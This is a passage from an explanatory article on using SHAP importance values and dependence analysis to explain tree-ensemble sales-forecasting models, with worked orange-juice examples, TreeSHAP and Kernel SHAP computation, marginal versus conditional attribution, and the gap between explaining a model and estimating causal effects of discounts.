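# Explaining a sales-prediction model with SHAP importance rankings and dependence plots, and why they do not show what causes sales

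## What a sales-prediction model does and the causal questions put to it

A sales-prediction model estimates how many units of a product a shop will sell in a given day or week, using information such as the price, the calendar and recent sales. Retailers use its forecasts to order stock and plan promotions. The more accurate models are usually too large to understand by reading them, so analysts use explanation methods. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most common, splits each forecast into one contribution per input. Analysts average these contributions to rank the inputs by importance, and plot them to see how the forecast varies with, say, the size of a discount.

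Managers who look at such charts often want to know what would happen to sales if they cut the price or bought more advertising. But the answer depends on how shoppers would respond, and a model can forecast sales very well without estimating that response correctly.

### The sales table

The model learns from a table. Each row describes one product in one shop on one day, or in one week for some retailers. One column holds the units sold, and the others hold the model's inputs, usually called features. Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting*, used a fairly typical table of daily records for hygiene products in 446 shops of a retailer in Southeast Europe. The features included prices, promotions, holidays, the days when pensions arrive, stock, the number of competitors within a kilometre, and summaries of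 sales over the preceding week, month and year. Advertising can also be a feature. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, sketch a model that predicts sales from warehouse inventory, marketing spend and several other features.

Only some of these columns are available when the forecast is due. A retailer knows its planned prices and the dates of holidays in advance, but learns its competitors' prices only as they appear. Hobor and colleagues sorted every feature by whether it is known in advance, because a model trained on information from the future looks accurate in testing and then fails in use.

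The sales column records what the shop sold, which is less than shoppers wanted whenever an item ran out. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of fresh-food sales in 18 Chinese cities, gives the example of strawberries that run out at 11 in the morning. The records show 100 units sold, although shoppers wanted 200. Unless someone corrects for this, the model learns the shop's supply problems along with its customers' habits.

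### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the discount exceeds 15%, whether the day is a Saturday, or whether last week's sales passed some threshold. Each row follows the branches to an end point, called a leaf. In the simplest version, the tree's forecast for a row is the average sales of the training rows in the same leaf. The fitting procedure picks the tests one at a time so that rows in the same leaf have similar sales.

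A single tree gives coarse forecasts that change a lot when the data change slightly, so practitioners combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the rows, usually with a random choice of features at each branch, and averages the results. Boosting builds the trees in sequence. Each new tree is fitted to reduce the error that the earlier ones left, as *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) explains for LightGBM, a widely used boosting program. The final forecast combines the outputs of all the trees. Both kinds of ensemble can learn from the data that discounts work differently at weekends, because a tree can test the weekday and then test the discount.

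LightGBM's reputation in retail owes much to the M5 competition of 2020, in which thousands of teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The winning entry, an average of LightGBM models, had an error 22.4% below that of the best standard benchmark (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) compares LightGBM with three newer kinds of model: pretrained forecasting models, a transformer neural network, and a "world model", which carries an internal state for each product forward under the planned prices and promotions. LightGBM and the world model had similar accuracy on products in the training data. LightGBM did better on fast sellers and heavily promoted lines, and worse on products absent from training. Only LightGBM and the world model had their settings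 tuned, so the study is less informative about the others. A tree ensemble such as LightGBM is still a reasonable example of the sales model a retailer is likely to have.

All these comparisons use held-out error. The analyst fits the model to earlier days, forecasts later days that were left out of the fitting, and measures how far the forecasts miss. The split has to be chronological, because a random split would let the model train on days later than some of those it is tested on. In the M5 competition, teams first received 1,913 days of sales. The next 28 days were for practice, and the 28 after that decided the ranking. The organisers squared each day's error, averaged the squares, divided by the average squared error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, and took the square root.

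The held-out days come from the same business as the training days, and managers set prices and promotions in much the same way on both. A low held-out error is therefore good evidence that the model will forecast well while those habits last, but much weaker evidence that it will forecast well on a day when a manager does something unusual.

### What an analyst wants from an explanation

The winner of the M5 competition built 220 models and averaged six of them for each product in each store. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran between 500 and 1,000 rounds of boosting per fit, with each round adding at least one tree, and averaged five such fits on most of their datasets. Any single test in a tree is easy to read, but the discount may appear in thousands of tests, at different thresholds and under different conditions. The model has no single coefficient for the discount, as a linear regression would.

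People want such a model explained for different reasons. A data scientist may suspect that a column leaks information from the future. A buyer may want to know why next week's forecast is so high before placing an order based on it. Gupta and Surendran imagine a chief executive whose team has built a highly accurate neural network to predict sales but cannot say how it reaches its predictions. The executive wants to know the intuition behind the model and what would happen if the company spent more on marketing.

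Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, uses a distinction from the explanation literature between a faithful explanation, which reflects what the model does, and a correct one, which reflects what happens in the world. A faithful explanation is enough for the data scientist looking for a leak, but the executive with a marketing budget also needs it to be correct, because a faithful explanation of a model that is wrong about the effect of marketing will repeat the model's error.

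### Three questions about one discount

Suppose a supermarket chain plans to sell orange juice at 20% off next Saturday in one of its shops. The model was built to predict how many cartons the shop will sell, and by Sunday morning the till records will show how close the prediction was.

Someone might instead ask how heavily the forecast relies on the discount, compared with the weekday or last week's sales. This question is only about the model, so an analyst can investigate it by changing the inputs and observing the output, without involving shoppers. SHAP values address this kind of question. A feature's SHAP value is the part of the difference between a forecast and the model's average prediction that SHAP attributes to that feature.

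The manager who has to pay for the discount will ask how many extra cartons it will sell. The answer depends on comparing two versions of the same Saturday, in the same shop and the same weather, one with the juice at 20% off and one with it at full price. The difference in sales is the causal effect of the discount. Only one version will happen, so if the chain runs the discount, it can never observe what that Saturday's sales would have been at full price. Statisticians call the sales under each version potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to non-experimental data. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) compares this approach with the other main one, which uses diagrams of cause and effect and is known mostly through the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

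Since nobody can observe the effect on a single Saturday, researchers usually aim for an average over many days and shops. Two expressions keep the questions apart:

- E[sales | discount] is the average of sales on days when the shop did in fact offer that discount.
- E[sales | do(discount)] is the average that sales would have if someone set that discount on all the days in question, whatever the shop would otherwise have charged.

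The average causal effect of 20% off is E[sales | do(20% off)] minus E[sales | do(full price)], where "do" marks an action. Without the "do", the subtraction compares average sales on days the chain chose to discount with average sales on days it chose not to. In *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) make the same distinction between E[q | p, x] and E[q | do(p), x], where p is the price, q is the quantity sold and x is the remaining features. A model that minimises its prediction error learns E[q | p, x], but a pricing decision needs E[q | do(p), x]. The two differ when retailers take expected demand into account in setting prices and the features do not record that demand.

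LightGBM had the lowest forecast error of the six methods that Hong and colleagues compared on a supermarket's breakfast-cereal sales. Yet on about 16% of rows, it predicted that sales would hold steady or rise after a 10% price increase. Some of these predictions may occur only because a tree-based forecast stays the same when a price rise crosses no threshold. Even so, a manager who took the model's response to price as the shoppers' response would be misled on those rows, and the held-out error would not have revealed the problem.

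Retailers do use forecasts in this way. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a system that predicts an article's sales at a given discount from its recent sales, recent discounts and full price. Another procedure then uses those predictions to choose the discounts. The designers constrain the model so that predicted sales never fall as the discount deepens. This rules out a response in the wrong direction, but the size of the response still comes from the historical association between discounts and sales.

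A manager asking about an effect also has to say over what period to count it. *Enhancing demand forecasting in retail* (Halgamuwe Hewage, Perera and Bandara, 2026) emphasises that demand drops after a promotion because shoppers have stocked up. A 20 per cent discount may therefore sell many extra cartons on Saturday but add far fewer to the month's total.

### Causal graphs and experiments

Gupta and Surendran describe another problem with typing a new marketing budget into a forecasting model. The analyst changes only the budget, but in the actual company a bigger campaign would raise demand and reduce inventory, which is another feature in the same row. Reasoning about this requires specifying which variables influence which others.

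A causal graph is a diagram of assumptions about which variables directly influence which others. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from discount to sales means that the discount directly influences sales. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. *Causal evidence in health decision making* stresses that the missing arrows matter at least as much as the ones drawn, since leaving one out means assuming there is no direct influence. The graph may also include variables that nobody has measured. It comes from knowledge of the business, and the sales table alone is rarely enough to determine the graph.

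In a causal graph, a confounder influences both the feature and sales. An upcoming holiday weekend, for example, leads the chain to discount juice and would lead shoppers to buy more of it even without the discount. A mediator lies on the path from the feature to sales, as when a discount poster draws more people into the shop and some of them buy juice. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, such as an empty shelf, which can result from a discount or a late delivery. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated, so among the days when the shelf ran empty, those without a discount will more often have had a late delivery.

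A variable can have more than one causal role. Wang and colleagues found that deeper discounts went with more frequent stock-outs, and a stock-out cuts the day's sales short. A stock-out is therefore a mediator between discount and sales as well as a collider of discount and delivery. The model's table does not record these roles. The holiday flag, the count of shoppers and the stock level are all columns of numbers, and the fitting procedure uses whichever of them reduces the error.

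The most direct way to learn a causal effect is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who or what receives the change. If the manager tossed a coin each morning to choose between 20% off and full price, neither the approaching holiday nor anything else that affects sales could influence the discount. Apart from the discount, the two groups of days would differ only by chance, and E[sales | discount] would equal E[sales | do(discount)]. Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, ran experiments like this across its stores in the early 1990s. It raised or lowered regular prices by 10% in many product categories, and the volume sold changed by about 3% over the following 16 weeks, according to Iyer.

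Iyer notes that merchants plan promotions for weeks they expect to be strong. Most of the discounts in a sales model's training data therefore appear alongside whatever made those weeks look promising.

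## How a SHAP value is computed for one forecast

Suppose the sales model forecasts 180 cartons of orange juice for the discounted Saturday, and the baseline, its average prediction over a set of background rows, is 135. SHAP divides the difference of 45 cartons among the features, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the rule's original purpose as evaluating in advance what each player can expect from a game with several players.

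### Dividing a joint gain

Suppose a shop owner earns nothing working alone, and each of two workers brings in £100 a day, but only if the owner takes part. Together the three make £200. To divide it by Shapley's rule, suppose they arrive one at a time in a random order. Each person's share is the average amount they add to the total when they arrive, taken over all six possible orders. A worker adds £100 if the owner is already there and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so each worker's share is £50. The owner adds nothing by arriving first, £100 by arriving second and £200 by arriving last. Each position is equally likely, so the owner's share is £100. The three shares add up to the £200 they make together.

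*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a single prediction as a game of this kind. The features are the players, and the gain to be divided is the prediction minus the baseline. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known for the row in question, and its worth, v(S), is the model's average prediction when only those values are known. This worth equals the baseline when no values are known and the forecast when all of them are.

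An older method, Shapley regression values, also uses Shapley's formula, but it retrains the model on every subset of the features and compares the resulting predictions. SHAP keeps the one trained model and averages its predictions over values that the unknown features could take.

The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, including the empty one. The last bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the features in S and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to order the features after i. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty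 coalition and for the pair, and 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions.

### A discounted weekend, worked through

A model with two features is small enough to explain by hand. Let D be 1 on days with the discount and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays. The model is

f = 100 + 20D + 40W + 20DW

The model predicts 100 cartons on a full-price weekday, 120 on a discounted weekday, 140 on a full-price weekend day and 180 on a discounted weekend day. Because of the interaction term DW, the discount adds 20 cartons to the forecast on a weekday but 40 on a weekend day. If all four combinations are equally common in the background data, the baseline is (100 + 120 + 140 + 180) / 4 = 135.

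Now take the discounted weekend day. If only the discount is known, the day could be a weekday or a weekend day, so v(D) = (120 + 180) / 2 = 150. If only the weekend is known, v(W) = (140 + 180) / 2 = 160. The usual ways of filling in an unknown feature give the same answer here because D and W are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain. There are two orders of arrival:

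| Order of arrival | Credit to the discount | Credit to the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, then weekend | 150 − 135 = 15 | 180 − 150 = 30 |
| Weekend, then discount | 180 − 160 = 20 | 160 − 135 = 25 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 17.5 | 27.5 |

The SHAP values add up to 45, the difference between the forecast and the baseline. The same calculation for the other three kinds of day gives the rest of this table:

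| Day | Forecast | Forecast minus baseline | SHAP value of D | SHAP value of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted weekend (D=1, W=1) | 180 | 45 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Discounted weekday (D=1, W=0) | 120 | −15 | 12.5 | −27.5 |
| Full-price weekend (D=0, W=1) | 140 | 5 | −17.5 | 22.5 |
| Full-price weekday (D=0, W=0) | 100 | −35 | −12.5 | −22.5 |

The discount has a SHAP value even on days without a discount. Half of the background days have a discount, so learning that a day has none lowers the expected forecast.

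The discount's SHAP value also differs between weekdays and weekends because of the interaction. On the discounted weekend, knowing only the discount raises the average prediction by 15, and knowing only the weekend raises it by 25. Knowing both raises it by 45, which is 5 more than the sum of the separate gains. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the extra 5. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines SHAP interaction values, which list such extras separately. Here they would be 15 for the discount, 25 for the weekend and 5 for the pair.

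Setting D to 0 on that day lowers the forecast from 180 to 140 cartons, a loss of 40, which is more than the discount's SHAP value of 17.5. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares the day with an average day, which already has half a discount, and because SHAP assigns part of the interaction between discount and weekend to the weekend. On a weekend, the discount's SHAP value is 17.5 with the discount and −17.5 without it, a difference of 35. The other 5 cartons come from the weekend's own SHAP value, which falls from 27.5 to 22.5 when the discount is removed.

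### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley derived the rule from a short list of requirements, or axioms. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry shows, the original list had three, one of which combined two conditions that later lists usually separate. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, uses the now familiar four, and only one way of dividing the gain satisfies them all:

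- Efficiency: the SHAP values add up to the forecast minus the baseline. An analyst can account for every carton of the difference, and can check the software by adding up its output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition have the same SHAP value. The order of the columns in the sales table therefore makes no difference.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has a SHAP value of zero. If the juice table also recorded the colour of the price label, and the colour was unrelated to the other features and unused by the model, it would get zero on every day.
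- Additivity: if a forecast is the sum of two models' forecasts, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the two models. Software can therefore explain the trees of an ensemble one at a time and add up the results. A team that averages several models, as the M5 winner did, can average their SHAP values too.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, which includes consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's SHAP value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

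The Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining trees, violates this property. It follows a row down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point, so it considers the features in only one order. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) compare two small models of disease risk. Model A tests for fever and then for cough, and predicts 80 for a person with both and 0 for everyone else. For a person with both symptoms, the average prediction goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so the Saabas method credits fever with 20 and cough with 40. Model B adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, and tests for cough before fever. The averages are now 25, 50 and 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough matters more in model B, but its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

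The same paper reports a study of whether people find Shapley's division natural. Thirty-four participants recruited online saw model A and divided the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This is fairly weak evidence for the method, because the two symptoms play identical roles in model A, so many other rules would also divide the points equally.

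### Too many coalitions, and Kernel SHAP

The juice example needed four coalitions. Each additional feature doubles the number, since it can be either in or out, so a model with M features has 2^M coalitions. That is about a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30, and the worth of each one is an average over many predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard for models in general, which means no known method stays fast in every case as features are added.

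Some simple models have a shorter formula for SHAP values. In a linear regression with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its value minus its average. Without the interaction term, the discount's SHAP value in the juice model would be 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 cartons.

For models of any kind, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into a weighted linear regression. Each data point in this regression is a coalition. Its inputs are a 1 for every known feature and a 0 for every unknown one, and its outcome is v(S). The regression looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, … that make v(S) as close as possible to φ₀ plus the φᵢ of the features in S. With the right weights on the coalitions, the fitted coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the right weights are

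weight(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight, because the denominator is zero. This forces the regression to reproduce the baseline and the forecast exactly, and a program can impose both as constraints instead of handling infinite numbers.

On the discounted weekend, the constraints are φ₀ = 135 and φ_D + φ_W = 45. The two remaining coalitions, the discount alone and the weekend alone, each have a weight of 1/2. Their gains are 15 and 25, which add up to 40, 5 less than the required 45. Because the weights are equal, least squares splits the shortfall evenly, and the coefficients are 17.5 and 27.5, as before.

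Coalitions that are almost empty or almost full get the most weight, because they come closest to showing what one feature adds alone or what the forecast loses without it. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has about 0.0014.

Kernel SHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a sample of the 2^M coalitions instead of all of them, so its answers contain sampling error. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer evaluations of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a similar accuracy. It can still be slow. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) estimated that computing precise sampled values for their experiments on a kidney-disease model with 333 features would have taken almost two days of processor time for SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

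The constraints make the SHAP values sum to the right total even when the individual values are badly off, so checking the sum does not reveal this sampling error. An analyst can gauge the error by repeating the calculation with different random samples and seeing how much the values change.

### TreeSHAP

Most sales models are tree ensembles, for which it is practical to calculate SHAP values exactly. TreeSHAP (Lundberg et al., 2018) does this using the number of training rows that went down each branch, which is stored in each tree.

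To find v(S) for one coalition, the program starts at the top of the tree. When it reaches a test on a known feature, it takes the row's branch. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. Suppose a tree tests the discount first and the weekend second, and the program needs v(W) for the discounted weekend. The discount is unknown, so the program takes both branches, each with a weight of one half. On each side it then takes the weekend branch. The result is 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 180 = 160, the same as before.

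Repeating this for every coalition would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any of them. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and handles all the coalitions together. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach that branch, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on coalition size. At each leaf, it calculates the contribution of every feature on the path. Other features make no difference to that leaf, so it can ignore them.

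The time is then proportional to T × L × H², where H is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor H² is 100, compared with 2^100, a 31-digit number, in the slow calculation. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of that depth and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. In the 2019 paper, they also checked the algorithm against the slow calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

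TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of v exactly, with no sampling error. But the branch counts define v, and they may not be a good way to fill in unknown values.

### Faster exact methods and the current software

Researchers are still looking for faster algorithms, partly because an analyst may want to explain millions of forecasts. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the average over orders with an integral. Suppose each feature other than the one being explained is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The explained feature's expected contribution then depends on p, and its average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is the SHAP value. On the discounted weekend, the discount adds 15 when the weekend is unknown and 20 when it is known. Its expected contribution is 15(1 − p) + 20p, or 15 + 5p, which averages 17.5.

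In a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in p, and its degree is lower than the number of different features on the longest path. A program can find the average of such a polynomial from its values at a few well-chosen points. Wettenstein and colleagues used eight points, which give the exact average up to degree 15, and found that eight were also enough in practice for very deep trees. On ordinary processors, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across 12 benchmark models.

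XGBoost, a boosting program that competes with LightGBM, switched to this method in June 2026, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* (2026). When analysts use the shap library, the standard software for SHAP, to explain an XGBoost model, the library uses XGBoost to do this calculation. Analysts who upgrade XGBoost therefore get the faster version without changing their code.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports larger speedups, of 15 to 30 times over the shap library, on five text-classification datasets, using trees up to 100 levels deep. The original TreeSHAP is slow on deep trees, so a sales model with shallow trees would probably gain less.

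The shap library can also fill in unknown features from an explicit set of background rows instead of the branch counts. This is slower because the running time grows with the number of forecasts multiplied by the number of background rows, so 10,000 forecasts and 1,000 background rows make 10 million pairs. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced WOODELF, a method that avoids going through the pairs. For each leaf, it groups the background rows by which tests on the path they pass and counts the rows in each group. It then computes the contributions once per group and looks them up for each forecast. Its running time grows with the number of forecasts plus the number of background rows, here 11,000. This preparation becomes impractical for deep trees, and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the method to handle them.

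SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026, as the most recent full version. According to its package page, the library can quickly compute exact SHAP values for XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, scikit-learn and PySpark tree models. A release candidate for version 0.53.0 lets graphics processors explain LightGBM models that use categorical features, such as shop or product group.

Analysts have good reason to record which version of the SHAP library they used. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected wrong SHAP values for rows with missing data in some scikit-learn tree models. Version 0.52.0 corrected how the GPU code handled missing values in XGBoost models. Sales tables often have gaps, such as an unrecorded competitor price, so these errors could affect a retailer's charts.

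### When the model predicts log sales

SHAP values have the same units as the output they explain. The juice model predicts cartons, so its SHAP values are in cartons. But many sales models predict the logarithm of sales, because discounts and holidays tend to change sales by a percentage and because the best sellers would otherwise dominate the error. The SHAP values of such a model add up in logs, which means that they multiply in units:

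predicted sales = exp(φ₀) × exp(φ₁) × exp(φ₂) × …

A SHAP value of 0.10 multiplies the forecast by exp(0.10) = 1.105, an increase of about 10.5%. A value of −0.10 multiplies it by 0.905, a decrease of about 9.5%.

If the model in the juice example instead predicts the natural logarithms of 100, 120, 140 and 180, the baseline is 4.882. On the discounted weekend, the discount has a SHAP value of 0.117 and the weekend has one of 0.194. Converted to cartons, the baseline is 131.9, which the discount multiplies by 1.124 and the weekend by 1.214, giving 180. The baseline is no longer 135 because averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average.

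The discount's 12.4% also does not correspond to a single number of cartons. It is 16.4 cartons when applied to the baseline, but 19.9 when applied after the weekend's increase. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) note that there is no simple way to convert SHAP values exactly when the output goes through a curved transformation such as this one. An analyst who wants contributions in cartons has to compute the SHAP values on the forecast after it has been converted to cartons. Kernel SHAP can do this because it uses only the model's predictions. Classification models raise the same issue. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes explaining one model either in probabilities or in log-odds, a logarithmic scale for probabilities.

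SHAP values can be on a different scale from the forecast, which can be easy to miss. Boosting programs offer Poisson and Tweedie objectives for count data, in which the trees predict the logarithm of expected sales and the program converts their total to cartons at the end. The SHAP values for the trees are still in logs. Adding the SHAP values to the baseline and comparing the total with the forecast shows which scale they are on.

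Logarithms also can't be used directly on days with no sales, since zero has no logarithm. A common remedy is to predict the logarithm of (sales + 1). A SHAP value of 0.10 then raises the predicted (sales + 1) by 10.5%. For a product that sells hundreds of units a day, this is almost the same as raising the sales forecast by 10.5%. For a product that would otherwise sell one unit, it raises the forecast to 1.21, an increase of 21%.

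## How SHAP fills in the features it leaves out

A fitted model cannot run with a column missing, so SHAP must supply values for the features that a coalition leaves out. In the juice example, the source of those values made no difference, because discounts were equally common on weekdays and at weekends. But retailers often time their discounts and adverts for busy periods, and then the source of the values can determine which feature gets the credit.

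### Marginal and conditional SHAP values

Let x be the row to explain, X a row drawn at random from the background data, S the known features and R the remaining ones. The two main choices are:

- Marginal SHAP values use v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The known features take their values from x, and the unknown ones take theirs from the background row, whatever the known values are.
- Conditional SHAP values use v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only rows that share the known values.

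To compute marginal values, the program copies a background row, replaces the known features' values with those from x, and runs the model. It repeats this for every background row and averages the predictions. In each copy, the unknown features' values all come from the same background row, so they keep their usual relationship to each other but lose their relationship to the known features.

Suppose a model forecasts the number of cartons sold in a day as f = 100 + 40W, where W is 1 on weekend days and 0 otherwise. The table also has a column A, which is 1 on days with adverts, but the model doesn't use it. Adverts run on every weekend day and on no other days, and half the days in the table are weekend days. The forecast for a weekend day is 140 cartons and the baseline is 120, so SHAP has 20 cartons to divide between the features.

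| For a weekend day | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Worth with nothing known | 120 | 120 |
| Worth with only W known | 140 | 140 |
| Worth with only A known | 120 | 140 |
| Worth with both known | 140 | 140 |
| SHAP value of W | 20 | 10 |
| SHAP value of A | 0 | 10 |

The two methods differ only when A alone is known. The marginal calculation still draws W from all days, so the average prediction stays at 120. The conditional calculation draws W only from days with adverts, which are all weekend days, so the average is 140. In the conditional calculation, A therefore adds 20 if it is included before W and nothing if it is included after. This averages to 10, so the advert feature gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

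This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which concerns the worth of coalitions. Under the conditional definition, adding A to the empty coalition changes its worth, even though changing A would never change a forecast.

### What the shap library's tree explainer does

In the shap library, an analyst can choose the method for a tree model simply by supplying background data or leaving it out. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree explainer by default computes marginal values if it receives background data, an option the library calls "interventional". Without background data, the explainer uses the "tree_path_dependent" option, which relies on the branch counts stored in the trees.

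The branch-count method was designed to estimate conditional values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general it estimates neither conditional nor marginal values, however large the dataset. Its results can also differ between trees that make the same forecasts but are arranged differently.

Suppose that adverts run on 90% of weekend days and 10% of weekdays. One tree tests only W. A second tests A first and then W on both sides, but gives the same forecasts. For a weekend day with adverts, the branch-count method gives W 20 and A 0 in the first tree, but W 12 and A 8 in the second. The marginal values are 20 for W and 0 for A in both trees. Filom and colleagues constructed a pair of trees for which the branch-count method ranks a different feature first in each tree on some rows.

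In practice, the branch-count values may be closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compared all three for a random forest trained on drug-use data. The branch-count values roughly followed the marginal ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. Frye and colleagues attribute this to trees' tendency to test such features first.

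### The argument for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined a coalition's worth as a conditional expectation. To make it easier to compute, they assumed the features were independent, which turns the conditional expectation into a marginal one. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether this approximation is a flaw.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation is the right definition. They think an explanation of a model should describe how its inputs affect its output. To find one input's influence, we set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. If the unknown inputs shift to match the known one, the result mixes its influence with theirs. Their main example has the same structure as the weekend and the adverts, with two identical features of which the model uses only one. Conditional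 values give credit to the unused feature, which they consider a failure.

They also tested both methods on linear models, taking the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal values came much closer to this than conditional values did. However, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that this product is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, even when its features are correlated. The test therefore shows how far conditional values can depart from the coefficients, but not whether the coefficients are the right standard.

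Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then set the top features in each ranking to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features near the top that had little or no influence on the model but were correlated with features that did.

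### Forecasts for days that cannot happen

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that features are very rarely independent in practice, and that assuming they are "may give very wrong explanations". One reason is that the marginal calculation can combine feature values that never occur together.

Suppose every promotion sells juice at £1.60 instead of £2, and the table has columns for the price and a promotion flag. The model forecasts 120 cartons on ordinary days and 160 on promotion days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. To compute marginal values for a promotion day, SHAP also uses the model's forecasts for the full price with the flag and the reduced price without it. The training data contain no such days, so fitting the model to them does not ensure that these forecasts are realistic.

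If the two forecasts are 160 and 120, the flag's SHAP value is 20 and the price's is 0. If they are 200 and 120, the flag's value is 30 and the price's is −10. The low price then appears to reduce the forecast, but the only evidence for this is the model's forecast for a kind of day that never happens. Held-out error would be the same for both versions of the model, because they make the same forecasts on every real day.

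*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) measured how often such combinations arise. It looked for rules by which one column determines another, as a date determines the month or a shop determines its region. Across its datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one rule, depending on the sampling method. Sales tables contain many columns calculated from other columns, so their rate is unlikely to be much lower.

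Impossible rows matter only if the model gives odd outputs for them. In a controlled test, Lee and colleagues built a model whose output depended only on age for every possible person. For impossible combinations of age and life stage, such as a 35-year-old labelled "older", they added an extra amount to the output. Kernel SHAP produced impossible combinations in 31.8% of coalitions, and it ranked life stage above age more often as the extra amount increased. Conditional SHAP still produced them in 4.8% of coalitions, because its estimate of which ages go with which life stages was slightly wrong, and it ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people. The model was designed to give odd outputs for impossible rows, so the test shows that the problem is possible but not how serious it is in an ordinary forecasting model.

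Frye and colleagues found frequent errors in the explanations of a model they had not designed to cause them. They trained it to detect unusual rows in synthetic data with 20 features. In each unusual row, five features broke the normal correlations, and an explanation counted as wrong if those five did not have the five largest SHAP values. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the unusual rows when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when it had the most. Conditional values were wrong far less often. Marginal values do especially badly on this task because filling in features without regard to the known ones creates more unusual rows. A sales model isn't trained to detect broken correlations, so its marginal values could well be wrong less often.

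### Two models with the same forecasts

Frye and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even if the model behaves sensibly everywhere. Suppose the fitting procedure had used the advert column instead of the weekend column, giving f = 100 + 40A. Because adverts run on exactly the weekend days, this model makes the same forecast as f = 100 + 40W on every day in the data. But the marginal values swap, giving adverts 20 and the weekend 0, while the conditional values stay at 10 each.

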